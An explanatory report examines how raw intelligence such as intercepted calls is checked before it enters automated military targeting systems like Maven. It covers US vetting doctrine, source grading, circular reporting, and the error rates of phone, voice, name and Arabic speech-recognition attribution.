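# Human vetting of raw intelligence before it enters automated military targeting systems

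## How does raw intelligence become a military target?

Targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack, in what order and by what means. They base these choices on intelligence such as recorded phone calls, drone video, satellite images, informants' reports, and database entries that may be many years old. In the past decade, some armies have added software that sorts far more of this material than any staff could read and proposes people and places to attack. The United States used one such system, the Maven Smart System, in its war with Iran in 2026. The Israeli army used another, Lavender, to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. People still formally decided whether to strike, but the information they were given depended on what material had entered the system and whether anybody had checked it.

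### Raw and finished intelligence

Raw intelligence is collected material that no analyst has yet evaluated, such as a recorded call or a phone's location at a given time. Finished intelligence is a report in which analysts have evaluated the material, weighed its sources and stated a judgment. A recording can be genuine and still raw, because nobody has yet asked who is speaking, whether the speaker knows anything, or whether he is joking.

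Much raw intelligence is signals intelligence, which comes from communications and other electronic emissions. It includes the content of calls and records of who contacted whom. Collectors find a communication by its selector, an identifier such as a phone number or account name. A selector leads to a line or an account, but someone still has to work out who was using it. Concluding that a phone, voice, message or name belongs to a particular person or group is called attribution.

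*Target Development Standards* (2016), an instruction from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, sets out how military staff should build the file on a target. It lets staff add an online persona to a person's file only once analysts judge with reasonable certainty that it belongs directly to that person. Until then, staff keep the persona as a separate "virtual" target, because they don't yet know whether one individual, several people or an organization is behind it.

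### From an intercepted call to a target file

In an invented example, a listening post records a call in which one man tells another that "the parts" will reach the warehouse by the river on Thursday.

Processing turns the signal into an audio file labeled with two phone numbers, the time and duration of the call, and perhaps the nearest cell towers. A linguist or a translation program then puts the speech into English. A word translated as "parts" might equally have meant "goods", but later readers see only the English. To check that choice, they need the item's provenance, the record of where the data came from, when, and who or what has altered it.

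An analyst now tries to establish who was talking and which warehouse he meant. The analyst also looks for corroboration, which is support from a source independent of the first, such as a satellite image of trucks unloading military equipment at the riverside. A second agency's report would not count if that agency had only read the transcript of the same call.

If the analyst is satisfied and writes a finished report, the warehouse can get an entry in a database. For US forces in 2016, this was the Modernized Integrated Database, the national repository for finished intelligence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff restricted who could write to it. Only accounts with a "responsible producer" code, which went to organizations with approved subject experts, could create, change or delete records in the controlled part. Other organizations could keep records in their own part or send proposed entries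 and corrections to the responsible producer for review. Analysts also had to choose a confidence level for each remark by hand, and the system entered "Truth Cannot Be Judged" if they forgot.

Raw material such as drone video and low-level tactical reports often does not fit into the database, so staff must put it in the target's electronic folder, where later reviewers can see everything the file is based on.

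Target development comes next. In US usage, a target is an entity that performs a function for the adversary and that forces might act against. It can be a facility, an individual, a piece of equipment, an organization or something virtual such as a website. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, cites an example from the instruction in which a front company that ships weapons for a terrorist network is a target, but the network itself is the adversary and not a target.

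The warehouse counts as a facility. Staff first record its name, location and function and give it a unique identifier. They then add a description that distinguishes it from its neighbors, an account of what it does for the enemy, a forecast of what the enemy would lose without it, a list of its critical parts, and the sources. Reviewers who did not build the file check it against the standards and send it back if it does not meet them. If the file passes, the warehouse becomes a candidate target.

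### What vetting decides and what validation decides

People outside the military often treat the next two decisions, vetting and validation, as one. Vetting means checking whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate, current and sufficient. Validation is the decision that forces may lawfully attack a vetted target and that an attack would serve the commander's aims.

| | Vetting | Validation |
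|---|---|---|
| Question | Does this place or person really do what the file states? | Is an attack lawful, within the rules of engagement, and useful to the commander? |
| Who decides | Intelligence agencies, by vote | The commander or a delegated senior officer, on a legal adviser's recommendation |
| Effect of a "no" | The agency records its reasons; the commander may still go ahead | The candidate comes off the target lists |

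The Joint Chiefs of Staff name four standard voters: the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (which handles imagery) and the National Security Agency (which handles signals). Each votes within its own discipline on whether the file describes the target correctly. It can concur, concur with comments, disagree with reasons, or abstain because it has no intelligence of its own to check the file against. If an agency never answers, staff cannot count that as an abstention and must record the missing response and tell whoever validates the target.

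Agencies normally get ten working days to review a batch of about 20 candidate targets. A commander who can justify the urgency may ask for answers within 48 hours or sooner.

Legal review cannot make up for wrong facts, because validation starts from the description that vetting was supposed to test. If the file on the riverside warehouse listed missile parts but the building held school furniture, a lawyer could apply the rules correctly to the file and still clear an attack on a civilian building.

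In the 2016 instruction, the Joint Chiefs wrote that the importance of vetting "cannot be overstated", but they allowed commanders to skip it, with a warning that doing so may significantly increase their operational risk. Units, personnel and equipment that are plainly military need no vetting. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the general US doctrine on targeting, is looser and makes vetting optional. The commander starts it for targets that are at high risk of mischaracterization or that may have both civilian and military uses. The agencies' answers do not limit the commander's authority to strike.

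The 2018 reasoning has some merit. Agencies have few people for this work, and requiring a vote on every target would take their time away from the difficult ones. But a staff that vets only risky entries has to know which entries are risky before anyone has vetted them, so it can miss an outdated entry that looks sound, such as a tidy record of a building that changed hands years ago.

Joint doctrine is due for revision within five years of signature, so details in these documents, such as the deadlines, may have changed. As Aftergood points out, the 2016 instruction covers the Department of Defense but not lethal operations by the CIA.

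### From validation to the strike

A validated target goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if the commander attaches conditions, such as a ban on certain weapons. Hospitals, schools, embassies and other protected places belong on a separate no-strike list. They can lose that protection if an enemy uses them for military purposes.

Validation happens twice. The earlier decision makes a target valid for planning. The later one makes it valid for engagement and puts it on the commander's prioritized list. Around that second decision staff choose an aimpoint and a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians, and assign aircraft or other forces. The Joint Chiefs of Staff arrange all this in a cycle of six phases:

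1. the commander's objectives and guidance
2. target development and prioritization
3. analysis of the available weapons and other means
4. the commander's decision and the assignment of forces
5. mission planning and execution
6. assessment of the results

The phases can overlap. During the fifth, staff check that planned targets are still at their recorded locations and that hitting them still serves the plan. Operators must also obtain positive identification, which means recognizing the target by sight, electronic signature or some other physical characteristic. For a building, this can confirm that the bomb is heading for the right one, but it may reveal little about what goes on inside.

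Forces attack some targets without months of planning. When a missile launcher appears on a road, for example, they use "dynamic targeting", a shorter sequence of finding the object, fixing its position, tracking it, choosing a response, attacking and assessing the result. The same general standards apply, but staff may know less about the target when they attack. The Joint Chiefs treat the target's file as complete once the intelligence meets the strike's operational and legal requirements.

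### What the Maven Smart System adds

A decision-support system is software that collects, ranks or recommends but leaves the formal decision to a person. Maven is the main American example. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, with Google as an early partner. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. The fullest public account of the resulting platform is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

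Maven puts many streams of data on one map, including drone video, several types of radar, signals intelligence and documents. The version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown a good deal. Image-recognition models search live satellite or drone pictures for objects and draw a yellow box around each potential target. Analysts can confirm or reject those labels.

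In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a user selects a detected target and sees which aircraft or other weapons are nearby. The software ranks them by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one, orders the strike on the same screen and watches the result.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, also let users question the system in ordinary language, upload documents for analysis and ask for possible courses of action. A former Maven technology chief has described the models taking in thousands of detections and looking for patterns over time. Anthropic's Claude supplied these functions at first. After a contract dispute in 2026, the Pentagon ordered its vendors to remove Claude from their military work, and Anthropic went to court over the order.

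Maven saves a lot of labor. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled analysts spending 97 percent of their time getting the data together and 3 percent analyzing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes, about 20 soldiers with Maven matched a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. CSIS concludes that the system can speed up decisions without a loss of rigor. But its figures measure speed and staffing, not how often the system proposed a person or place that was not a target (a false positive) or what share of the cases it flagged were correct (its precision). Precision depends partly on the base rate, the share of a population that has the property the system is looking for. Automation may also let more mistakes through, because staff who copied detections by hand from one system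 to another had to look at them and presumably caught some errors.

Maven has spread quickly. Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, reported a plan for thousands of users at five combatant commands. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that a Pentagon official told a conference the system had about 50,000 users by January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. That March, the Pentagon's deputy secretary ordered staff to make Maven a permanent budgeted program by the end of the fiscal year. Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, Terrill (2026) reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*.

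Other countries are buying Maven too. *Poland Purchases Palantir's Maven Software* (Weeks, 2026) reports that Poland signed a five-year contract on November 27. The price was about $300 million. *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a rollout across the Polish forces.

According to Harper, the same AI chief told the September conference that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the Iran war, or about 340 a day. At 20 candidates a batch, the agencies would have had to vet 17 batches every day to keep up. This comparison is rough, because staff will have prepared many of those targets before the war and plainly military equipment needs no vetting. We can't tell from it how many strikes went ahead unvetted, but it gives an idea of how much faster the software works than the 2016 procedure assumed.

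### Where a person can check

A person can stop a mistake at three points along this route.

- **When data enters.** Somebody checks the translation, the attribution, the source and the date before the item goes into a database or a feed. In the 2016 system the responsible producer guarded this point for finished intelligence. CSIS describes no equivalent for the feeds that go into Maven.
- **When staff or software propose a target.** Reviewers examine the file and the agencies vote on it. In Maven, an analyst confirms or rejects the label on an image.
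- **When a commander approves a strike.** The commander and a lawyer decide whether to attack, and operators confirm the target once more. Automation bias is a particular danger here: the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately.

Most of what follows concerns the check at entry. Later reviewers receive any error it misses presented as an established fact, with an identifier and a map location, and they may have only hours or minutes to question it.

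A target's record can also become outdated after it enters the system, because a building can change its use while its record stays the same. This happened with the school in Minab, Iran, that US forces struck in February 2026. In 2016, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told staff to monitor listed targets continually but to vet them again only if somebody observed a significant change in the target's function, so a change that nobody notices doesn't lead to new vetting.

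Under the instruction, each command sets a limit on how old the intelligence behind a listed target may be. Once a target passes the limit, staff must notify the officer who validates targets, and the target must be vetted and validated again before it can return to the list. In peacetime planning, staff must recheck maps and images of targets every five years. In a crisis, when they have the least time, they must recheck every relevant map and image as quickly as possible before operations begin.

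## What should an analyst check before an intercept or an identity is trusted?

Before a recorded call can support an attack, an analyst has to establish what the speakers said, who they were, and what is at the place they mentioned, in that order. If the translation is wrong, for example, an analyst who identifies the speaker correctly will still attribute to them something they didn't say.

In an invented case, a listening post records a man at 17:50 telling another that he will "bring the delivery tonight" to "the garage". A database links the caller's number to Anton, whom an informant named two years ago as a weapons courier for an armed group. An analyst reading this quickly might conclude that Anton is taking weapons to the garage tonight.

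### The recording and the words

The analyst first checks whether the recording is complete and authentic. The phone network's log shows a call of 58 seconds, but the audio file lasts only 40. The missing 18 seconds could contain the word "insulin" or "rockets", so the analyst looks for the rest and notes the gap if it can't be found. A file from a partner agency is harder to authenticate than one straight from the army's own equipment, because somebody along the way could have cut it or made it with voice-cloning software. Even a genuine recording can mislead if the two men suspected someone was listening and staged the conversation.

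Next, someone who knows the language checks the transcript against the audio, preferably listening before reading it, since people tend to hear the words they expect. In this call, a truck passes just as the caller begins his sentence. The transcript has "I'll bring", but the new listener hears "he'll bring". If that is right, the caller is only talking about the courier, and the system is about to mark the wrong man. A transcription program might have printed "I'll" without marking the word as uncertain.

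The translation needs its own check, because a correct transcript can still be mistranslated. In many languages the present tense covers both plans and habits, so the same words could mean "I'll bring the delivery tonight" or "I bring the delivery in the evenings". The first is an event the army might want to stop, and the second could just describe somebody's job. A careful translator gives both readings and explains which is more likely in the local dialect.

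### The speaker

The analyst needs to know how the database came to list the number under Anton's name. In this case the informant copied it from another man's contact list. Nobody has seen Anton use the phone since. He could have sold it, lent it to a relative or given up the number, which the phone company could then have reissued to a stranger.

So the analyst looks for recent evidence that the caller is Anton: the other man addressing him by name, a voice comparison, or a match between the phone's overnight location and Anton's current home. All of these can be wrong. A voice comparison depends on an older recording that somebody attributed to Anton, and that attribution may be no more reliable than the new one.

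The analyst must also ask who else could fit the evidence. Anton has a younger brother, Pavel, who lives at the same address and drives for a medical supplier. The phone's overnight location fits both of them, but an analyst who hadn't thought of Pavel could easily count it as evidence that Anton uses the phone.

A person's contacts can mislead in a similar way. *Final Paper* (Williams, 2026), an account of working as a US Air Force targeting analyst, describes link charts, diagrams that connect people, places and events. If a leader passes all messages through a deputy or go-between, that person will have the most connections on the chart, and analysts can mistake them for the leader.

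### What the phrase means and what is at the garage

Even if Anton is the caller, "delivery" could be a code word, a box of bread or a joke. The analyst reads earlier calls from the same phone. If the caller used the word on six previous Tuesdays and drove to a clinic after each call, the innocent reading becomes much more likely. If he has never used the word before and normally delivers nothing, it deserves more attention. This takes time that analysts may not have. Williams often has only days, or even hours, to make a recommendation.

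The analyst also checks what the garage is used for now, when it was last photographed, and whether it or a neighboring building is on the no-strike list. The file describes a repair workshop, based on a satellite image from 14 months ago, but a new image shows two ambulances in the yard.

If the garage is on the no-strike list, that can settle the matter. If it isn't, the analyst has learned much less, because the list contains only places that somebody has entered. An ambulance station keeps its legal protection even if staff forgot to list it.

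Williams tells team members to "constantly check and re-check" the latest information on their targets, partly so that forces don't waste weapons on something they have already hit. Rechecking would also reveal when a workshop has become an ambulance station.

### Why two reports can be one piece of evidence

Last, the analyst looks for corroboration. A drone video of men loading crates from a known arms store into Anton's van would count.

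Suppose the listening post shares its transcript with a partner agency. To protect the source, the partner leaves out the intercept and writes that "a reliable contact" expects a weapons transfer at the garage. A third office reads this and adds a warning to its daily summary. The file now contains documents from three organizations, all based on a single sentence from the same call. This is called circular reporting, where a claim returns to the analyst in another form and appears to confirm itself.

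Simple arithmetic shows how much difference this can make. Suppose the analyst thought beforehand that a weapons transfer that night had a one in ten chance, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that the listening post is four times as likely to hear a call like this on a night with a transfer as on a night without one.

- **The call alone** multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 9, or about 31 percent.
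- **The call and an equally strong independent sighting** multiply them by four twice, to 16 to 9, or 64 percent.
- **The call and two reports derived from it** leave them at 31 percent. Once the transcript existed, the other offices would have written their reports whether or not any weapons were moving.
- **Software that counts those three documents as independent** multiplies by four three times and gets 64 to 9, or about 88 percent.

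To catch this, the analyst has to trace every report to its origin, because reports with different wording or from different kinds of source can still come from the same person. If Anton also told an informant about the delivery, the informant and the intercept both depend on Anton's word. Together they are good evidence that he said it, but if he was boasting, both are wrong about the delivery.

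### The Admiralty grades

Analysts record some of these judgments as a two-character grade, with a letter rating the source and a number rating the information. The British Admiralty's intelligence division devised this system during the Second World War, and NATO adopted it. Dragos, in *STANAG 2511*, reproduces the definitions from a 2003 NATO agreement. NATO has since replaced that agreement but kept the two six-step scales.

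| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable: tried and trusted | 1 | Confirmed: certainly from a different source than the existing information |
| B | Usually reliable: successful before, but with some doubt | 2 | Probably true: perhaps not independent, but earlier reports make it likely enough |
| C | Fairly reliable: used occasionally, with some confidence | 3 | Possibly true: too little confirmation, but no conflict with the target's known behavior |
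| D | Not usually reliable: wrong more often than right | 4 | Doubtful: tends to conflict with known behavior |
| E | Unreliable: has earned no confidence | 5 | Improbable: contradicts earlier reports or clearly conflicts with known behavior |
| F | Cannot be judged: never used before | 6 | Cannot be judged: nothing to compare it with |

By definition, an analyst may use "1" only when certain that the information comes from a different source than the existing reports, which rules out circular reporting, at least on paper. The partner agency's report about the garage can't meet that test, however confidently it is worded.

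Anton's call is hard to grade because a single letter has to cover both the listening post and Anton. The post has a good record of capturing what people say, so it might earn a B. Anton has no record as a truthful speaker, so he would get an F. If the call is marked B, a later reader may think the grade applies to Anton.

A more serious weakness of the number is that an error already in the file can make later errors look credible and a correction look doubtful. An item can be rated 3 simply because it doesn't conflict with what analysts already believe about the target. If the old report wrongly made Anton a weapons courier, an ambiguous remark about a delivery fits his supposed pattern and gets a 3. An accurate report that he has never worked for the group conflicts with the file and gets a 4 or 5.

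Raters are supposed to judge the letter and the number of a grade independently, so that the same source can get a B2 for one item and a B6 for the next, but in practice they mostly choose matching pairs such as A1, B2 or C3. When researchers in the 1970s had US Army captains interpret the codes in two different tasks, about a third of the answers were inconsistent or ambiguous. The grades are still useful, since a reader who sees a B6 knows that nobody could judge whether the claim was true, but they can't replace the reasons behind them.

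### Directives 203 and 206

The American standards require analysts to write down more of those reasons. These standards come from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies.

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, sets nine standards for analysis. Four apply directly to Anton's call. They require analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate information from assumptions and judgments, and consider other explanations. The other five cover relevance to the reader, clear argument, changes from earlier judgments, accuracy, and the use of graphics.

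The description of sources can include their completeness, their age, possible deception and the technical details of collection. For the call, it would mention the missing 18 seconds and the two-year-old link to the phone.

The report would change even more if it separated information from judgment. The presence of the word "delivery" in the recording is information. The claim that the delivery consists of weapons is a judgment, and the claim that Anton still uses the phone is an assumption. The whole case depends on that assumption, so the analyst should state it and explain what follows if it is wrong. The report should also include Pavel and the medical supplier as an alternative explanation.

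Directive 203 also standardizes the language of probability:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Based on the call alone, a weapons transfer is "unlikely" on this scale, at 31 percent. The software would rate it "very likely", at 88 percent, because it counted three documents as three sources.

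Confidence is separate from likelihood and describes how good the basis for a judgment is. An analyst might write: "A weapons transfer tonight is unlikely. We have low confidence in this judgment because it rests on one incomplete recording and an old attribution." ODNI's directive forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse them. But it doesn't define high or low confidence, and agencies have used the terms inconsistently.

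Under Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, analysts should cite the most original source that gives the information in a usable form. For the garage, that is the intercept, not the partner's report about it. Analysts must also describe the source when its information is much older or newer than its publication date, which would reveal when a new report repeats a two-year-old phone link.

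ODNI also strongly encourages a summary of the sources as a whole, identifying which ones are "meaningfully corroborative or conflicting". An analyst who had to write that summary would have a good chance of noticing that the three documents about the garage come from one call. But the summary is optional, and a hurried office may leave it out.

### What a name and a score leave out

Now suppose that none of this reaches the targeting system except one line: "Anton, 0.88".

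The number has no clear meaning. It could be the chance that the voice is Anton's, that Anton belongs to the group, or that weapons will move tonight. Even if there is an 88 percent chance that the voice is his, he may be delivering insulin. The number also combines likelihood and confidence, so a score based on months of observation looks the same as one based on a copied rumor.

A reviewer who opens the entry can't ask the useful questions, because it has no audio to replay, no other translation and no date on the phone link. It also doesn't mention Pavel. The reviewer can only check whether 0.88 is above or below a threshold.

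Errors are also harder to correct without provenance. Suppose that a week later somebody learns that Pavel has had the phone for a year. If the entries carried their provenance, staff could find and recalculate every one that relied on the old link. Otherwise, they may correct the phone entry but leave Anton's score unchanged, along with the scores of people whom the software flagged for calling him. ODNI expects agencies to have procedures to prevent, find and correct errors in personal information in their analytic products, but staff can't correct an error in a score if they don't know what went into it.

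A score can help staff decide which of 10,000 recordings to listen to first, and a wrong score then mostly wastes somebody's time. A wrong score is much more dangerous when it supports a proposal to attack.

### Which products the rules cover

The standards apply at different points, and mostly to documents that analysts write.

| Standard | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Admiralty grades | Items of information in NATO intelligence reports |
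| Directive 203 | Analytic products of the US intelligence agencies |
| Directive 206 | Types of analytic product that agencies have put on a central list and share outside the agency |
| Joint Chiefs' 2016 instruction | Target files and the target database |

Congress required ODNI to make someone responsible for the quality of "finished intelligence products", and Directive 203 put the standards in writing, but an intercept that goes straight from a listening post into software is not a finished product.

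Databases are harder to classify. ODNI says a database can count as a disseminated product if an agency's analysts created it and the agency reviewed it and sent it to outside users. A curated target database might qualify if the agency put it on the central list. A live feed of intercepts, or a ranking that software produces from one, would not easily fit that description. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) extends the sourcing rules to "all analytic products", but that still excludes raw material.

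A newer standard deals with AI directly, but only for open sources such as social media posts and commercially available data, so it does not cover Anton's call. According to Pangea Research, it covers how analysts should document their use of an AI tool, which Directives 203 and 206 do not. Like those directives, it applies to the products that analysts write.

In a crisis, or for urgent or unit-level military operations, ODNI lets agencies send out even a covered product without full sourcing if they reissue it with the sources within 30 days. A report about a delivery that night could therefore reach a commander weeks before a reader can see that it depends on one call.

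None of these public rules requires an analyst to make the checks before raw intelligence enters an automated system. The Joint Chiefs' vetting procedure comes closest, but it starts after staff have built a target file, and a commander can skip it. Classified rules or local procedures may go further, but outsiders cannot confirm that.

In Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), a US Army officer who works with AI argues, as many people in the field would, that analysts already verify the intelligence, lawyers review it and commanders decide. But the officer also worries that reviewers increasingly confirm a model's logic when they should be challenging it. Reviewers have little basis for a challenge if they are given only a name and a score.

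Analysts can't check every call at entry, because an army collects far more calls than its linguists can hear and has to store them before anybody can search them. The system could store Anton's call with an "unverified" label, without treating it as a fact about Anton, and leave it out of any target proposal until an analyst has checked it. OpenCTI, a civilian platform for intelligence on cyber threats, already does something similar. Its *Reliability and Confidence* explains that the platform takes account of how reliable a source is when it filters incoming data.

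## How reliably can a phone, a voice or a name be tied to a person?

The case against Anton depended on a database entry that linked his name to a phone number. Researchers regularly measure how often software confuses two voices or gets a word wrong. There are hardly any public error rates for linking phones to names, although the best-documented wrong attribution began with a phone. In September 2010, US forces bombed an election convoy in Takhar, in northern Afghanistan, because analysts had concluded that two different men were the same person.

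### Phones

Collectors can track a mobile phone by the identity number of its SIM card or handset. Even precise tracking may not reveal who is holding the phone. A fix accurate to five meters shows which house the phone is in, but several people there may use it.

Vice's *The Problem with Using Metadata to Justify Drone Strikes* reports that, according to leaked US military documents, signals intelligence made up more than half of the intelligence behind targets in Yemen and Somalia. The person who leaked them, giving an impression rather than a count, called the number of misattributed selectors "stunning" and said analysts sometimes learned only months or years later that a supposed target's phone had been "his mother's phone the whole time".

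SIM registration records are of limited help in tying a phone to a person. In March 2025, the Taliban-run communications ministry said that 18 million of Afghanistan's 26 million SIM cards were registered, which left almost a third without a registered owner, according to Afghanistan International's *Registered 18 Million SIM Cards In Afghanistan, Says Taliban* (2025). Even a registered card may have changed hands. The Express Tribune's *Karachi police arrest suspect for selling illegal SIMs to Afghan national* describes a man who admitted selling more than 400 cards to one buyer. Another suspect said that criminal groups used such cards and often destroyed them after robberies. The police still had to find out whose names the cards were registered under, and those people may never have held them.

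An army could estimate its error rate by checking who was carrying the phone each time it captured a target, but after an air strike there may be nobody on the ground to check. The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush* reports that by February 2013, air strikes in Operation Haymaker, a US campaign in northeastern Afghanistan, had hit no more than 35 of their intended targets, while the military recorded more than 200 other people as "enemy killed in action". An intelligence source told the outlet that it was common to label the dead as enemies until somebody proved otherwise. These figures don't measure how often phones were tied to the wrong person, since many of the 200 were presumably just near the target. But a force that counts unidentified dead as enemies will rarely discover such errors.

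### Voices

Automatic speaker recognition scores how alike the voices in two recordings are. A neural network turns each recording into a long list of numbers, and its developers train it to produce similar lists for the same person, whatever that person is saying. One common kind of list is the x-vector, which Farhadipour, Liu and colleagues (2025) used for telephone speech in *CL-UZH submission to the NIST SRE 2024 Speaker Recognition Evaluation*. The software measures how close the two lists are, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a match.

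Raising the threshold for a match means the system accepts fewer strangers but misses more true matches. Researchers often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where both errors are equally common. At an equal error rate of 5 percent, the system accepts 5 percent of strangers and rejects 5 percent of true matches.

The equal error rate treats both mistakes as equally bad, which they aren't if a match can help to get somebody killed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has run public tests of these systems for decades, therefore ranks them by a cost:

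cost = (cost of a miss × share of true matches × miss rate) + (cost of a false match × share of strangers × false-match rate)

NIST's 2024 speaker recognition test was closer to intelligence work than a test on clean studio recordings would be. *Analysis of ABC Frontend Audio Systems for the NIST-SRE24* (2025) reports that the organizers used noisy phone conversations and sound from videos, and paired recordings across languages. Some test clips lasted only about five seconds. Samples of the known speaker could be as short as ten seconds, and some had several people talking.

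All of these conditions make the comparison harder. A five-second clip contains only a few of the sounds a person makes, so the list of numbers depends heavily on which words were spoken. Noise and phone equipment also alter the recording, so two strangers on the same bad line can seem more alike than they are. In one part of the NIST test, most of the training data was telephone speech, but the systems also had to handle video. An army has a similar problem if it wants to recognize a commander on the phone but its only confirmed sample of the commander's voice comes from a propaganda video.

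TidyVoice, a 2026 challenge in recognizing speakers across languages, shows the effect of language most clearly. *Simple Language Normalization Wins* (2026) reports that one team's system had an equal error rate of 0.75 percent in the easiest condition of its development tests and 5.18 percent in the hardest. In the hardest condition, recordings of the same person were in two different languages, while recordings of different people were in the same language. The system's scores depended partly on whether the languages matched, not just the voices. The team improved its results by removing the 30 components of the voice lists that varied most with language. When it removed 50, the results got slightly worse, because some of those components also helped to tell speakers apart.

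On the challenge's final test, the team's best system had equal error rates between 6.77 and 12.89 percent, depending on the task and the languages. It scored between 0.44 and 0.69 on a NIST-style cost measure, on which a system that ignored the recordings would normally score 1.

These rates determine how strong a match is as evidence. At 0.75 percent, a match multiplies the odds that two recordings come from the same person by about 132. At 5.18 percent it multiplies them by 18, and at 12.89 percent by less than 7. If an analyst thinks Anton and Pavel are equally likely to be the caller, a match with Anton's voice at 12.89 percent would be wrong about one time in eight. The risk is probably greater, because brothers tend to sound more alike than the strangers in a test. And if software searches a whole country's calls for one voice, even a low rate of false matches will flag many people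 wrongly.

### Names

Many people can share a name, so name matching has no single error rate. The rate depends on how common the name is and how long a list the software searches.

In Helmand, southern Afghanistan, at least two men with Taliban careers were called Abdul Salam. Afghan Eye (2022) suggests that people confused them when the Afghan government offered to free a captured commander if his brother, Abdul Salam Abid, changed sides. It describes a similar mix-up in Kandahar over several men named Abdul Razzaq.

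Transliteration, the conversion of a name from one script to another, makes it harder to match a name to a person. Arabic and the main Afghan languages usually leave out short vowels in writing, so the same written name can become Muhammad, Mohammed or Mohamed in English. Software that requires identical spelling will miss some records of the same person, while software that accepts similar spellings will merge some records of different people.

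Even careful writers can give the same person different names. A newspaper report quoted by Columbia Journalism Review gave the name of the parliamentary candidate whose convoy US forces bombed in Takhar as Abdul Wahid Khurasani, but Clark (2014), in *The Takhar Case*, calls him Abdul Wahab Khorasani. Khurasani and Khorasani are spellings of one name, but Wahid and Wahab are normally different names. A reader can tell from the context that both articles are about the same man, but a program comparing two database entries may have no context.

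Aliases are harder still, because an analyst can use one to explain away a contradiction. If a man answers a suspect's phone and gives another name, he may be somebody else or the suspect using a false name. An analyst who is already sure the phone is the suspect's will tend to believe the name is false.

### Machine transcription of Arabic

Researchers score a transcription program by its word error rate, which is the number of words it got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words spoken. One wrong word in a ten-word sentence gives a rate of 10 percent. The rate can exceed 100 percent because a program can add any number of words.

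Most programs do best on Modern Standard Arabic, the language of news broadcasts and formal writing. On the phone, people speak their own dialect. *Arab Voices* (2026) tested 14 models on both:

| Variety | Lowest word error rate | Highest word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Modern Standard Arabic | 10% | 39% |
| Kuwaiti | 19% | 86% |
| Ta'izzi-Adeni (Yemen) | 29% | 125% |
| Sanaani (Yemen) | 35% | 188% |
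| Gulf Arabic | 54% | 214% |
| Mesopotamian (Iraq) | 71% | 271% |
| North Mesopotamian (Iraq) | 75% | 368% |

Later tests give better figures. For *Almieyar* (2026), speakers of many dialects described pictures in recordings they sent over Telegram. The word error rate was 34.9 percent for the best system, OpenAI's GPT-4o-transcribe, and 49.5 percent for Whisper large-v3, an OpenAI model that anyone can download.

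In *Sada-ASR*, Khaled, Abd-Elnaser and colleagues (2026) report an error rate of 11.69 percent for their own company's system on a 120-hour test of standard Arabic and eight dialects, against 13.51 percent for its strongest competitor, from Microsoft. For Lebanese speech, the company's system had an error rate of 24.96 percent and Microsoft's had 23.05 percent. The company sells voice agents for customer service, and its results may not carry over to a bad line or to people who are trying not to be understood.

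The results vary this much partly because the recordings differ and partly because dialects have no single accepted spelling. Khaled and colleagues found that their system lost points on Lebanese mostly because it used standard Arabic forms of the words and transcribed less literally, and a linguist might not mind some of those errors.

Other transcription errors are small but serious. In *Almieyar*, many mistakes involved weak letters (the ones that often stand for vowels) and short grammatical parts of words. The first letter of an Arabic verb can be the only difference between "I bring" and "he brings", which was also the uncertainty in Anton's call. A transcript with a low error rate can therefore still lead to the wrong person being identified as the courier.

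### Text that nobody spoke

Speech recognition can also produce fluent sentences that nobody said. In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from recordings made for research on aphasia, a language disorder. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1 percent of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences. Of these inventions, 38 percent were harmful, for example because they described violence or made up associations between people. Inventions were more common when speakers paused for longer.

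Invented text is much more common when a clip contains no speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a test in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3 percent of such clips, often a stock phrase like those in subtitles. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 86.88 percent on another collection of clips, which fell to 27.33 percent when the researchers adjusted the model's internal signals. The adjustment slightly reduced accuracy on real speech.

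Intercepted calls contain plenty of silence, such as when a caller waits on the line or puts the phone down without hanging up, and transcription software can invent speech to fill it. A filter for known stock phrases can remove many of these inventions, but it would miss an invented remark about a weapon. Somebody has to listen to the recording to catch that.

### The Associated Press cases

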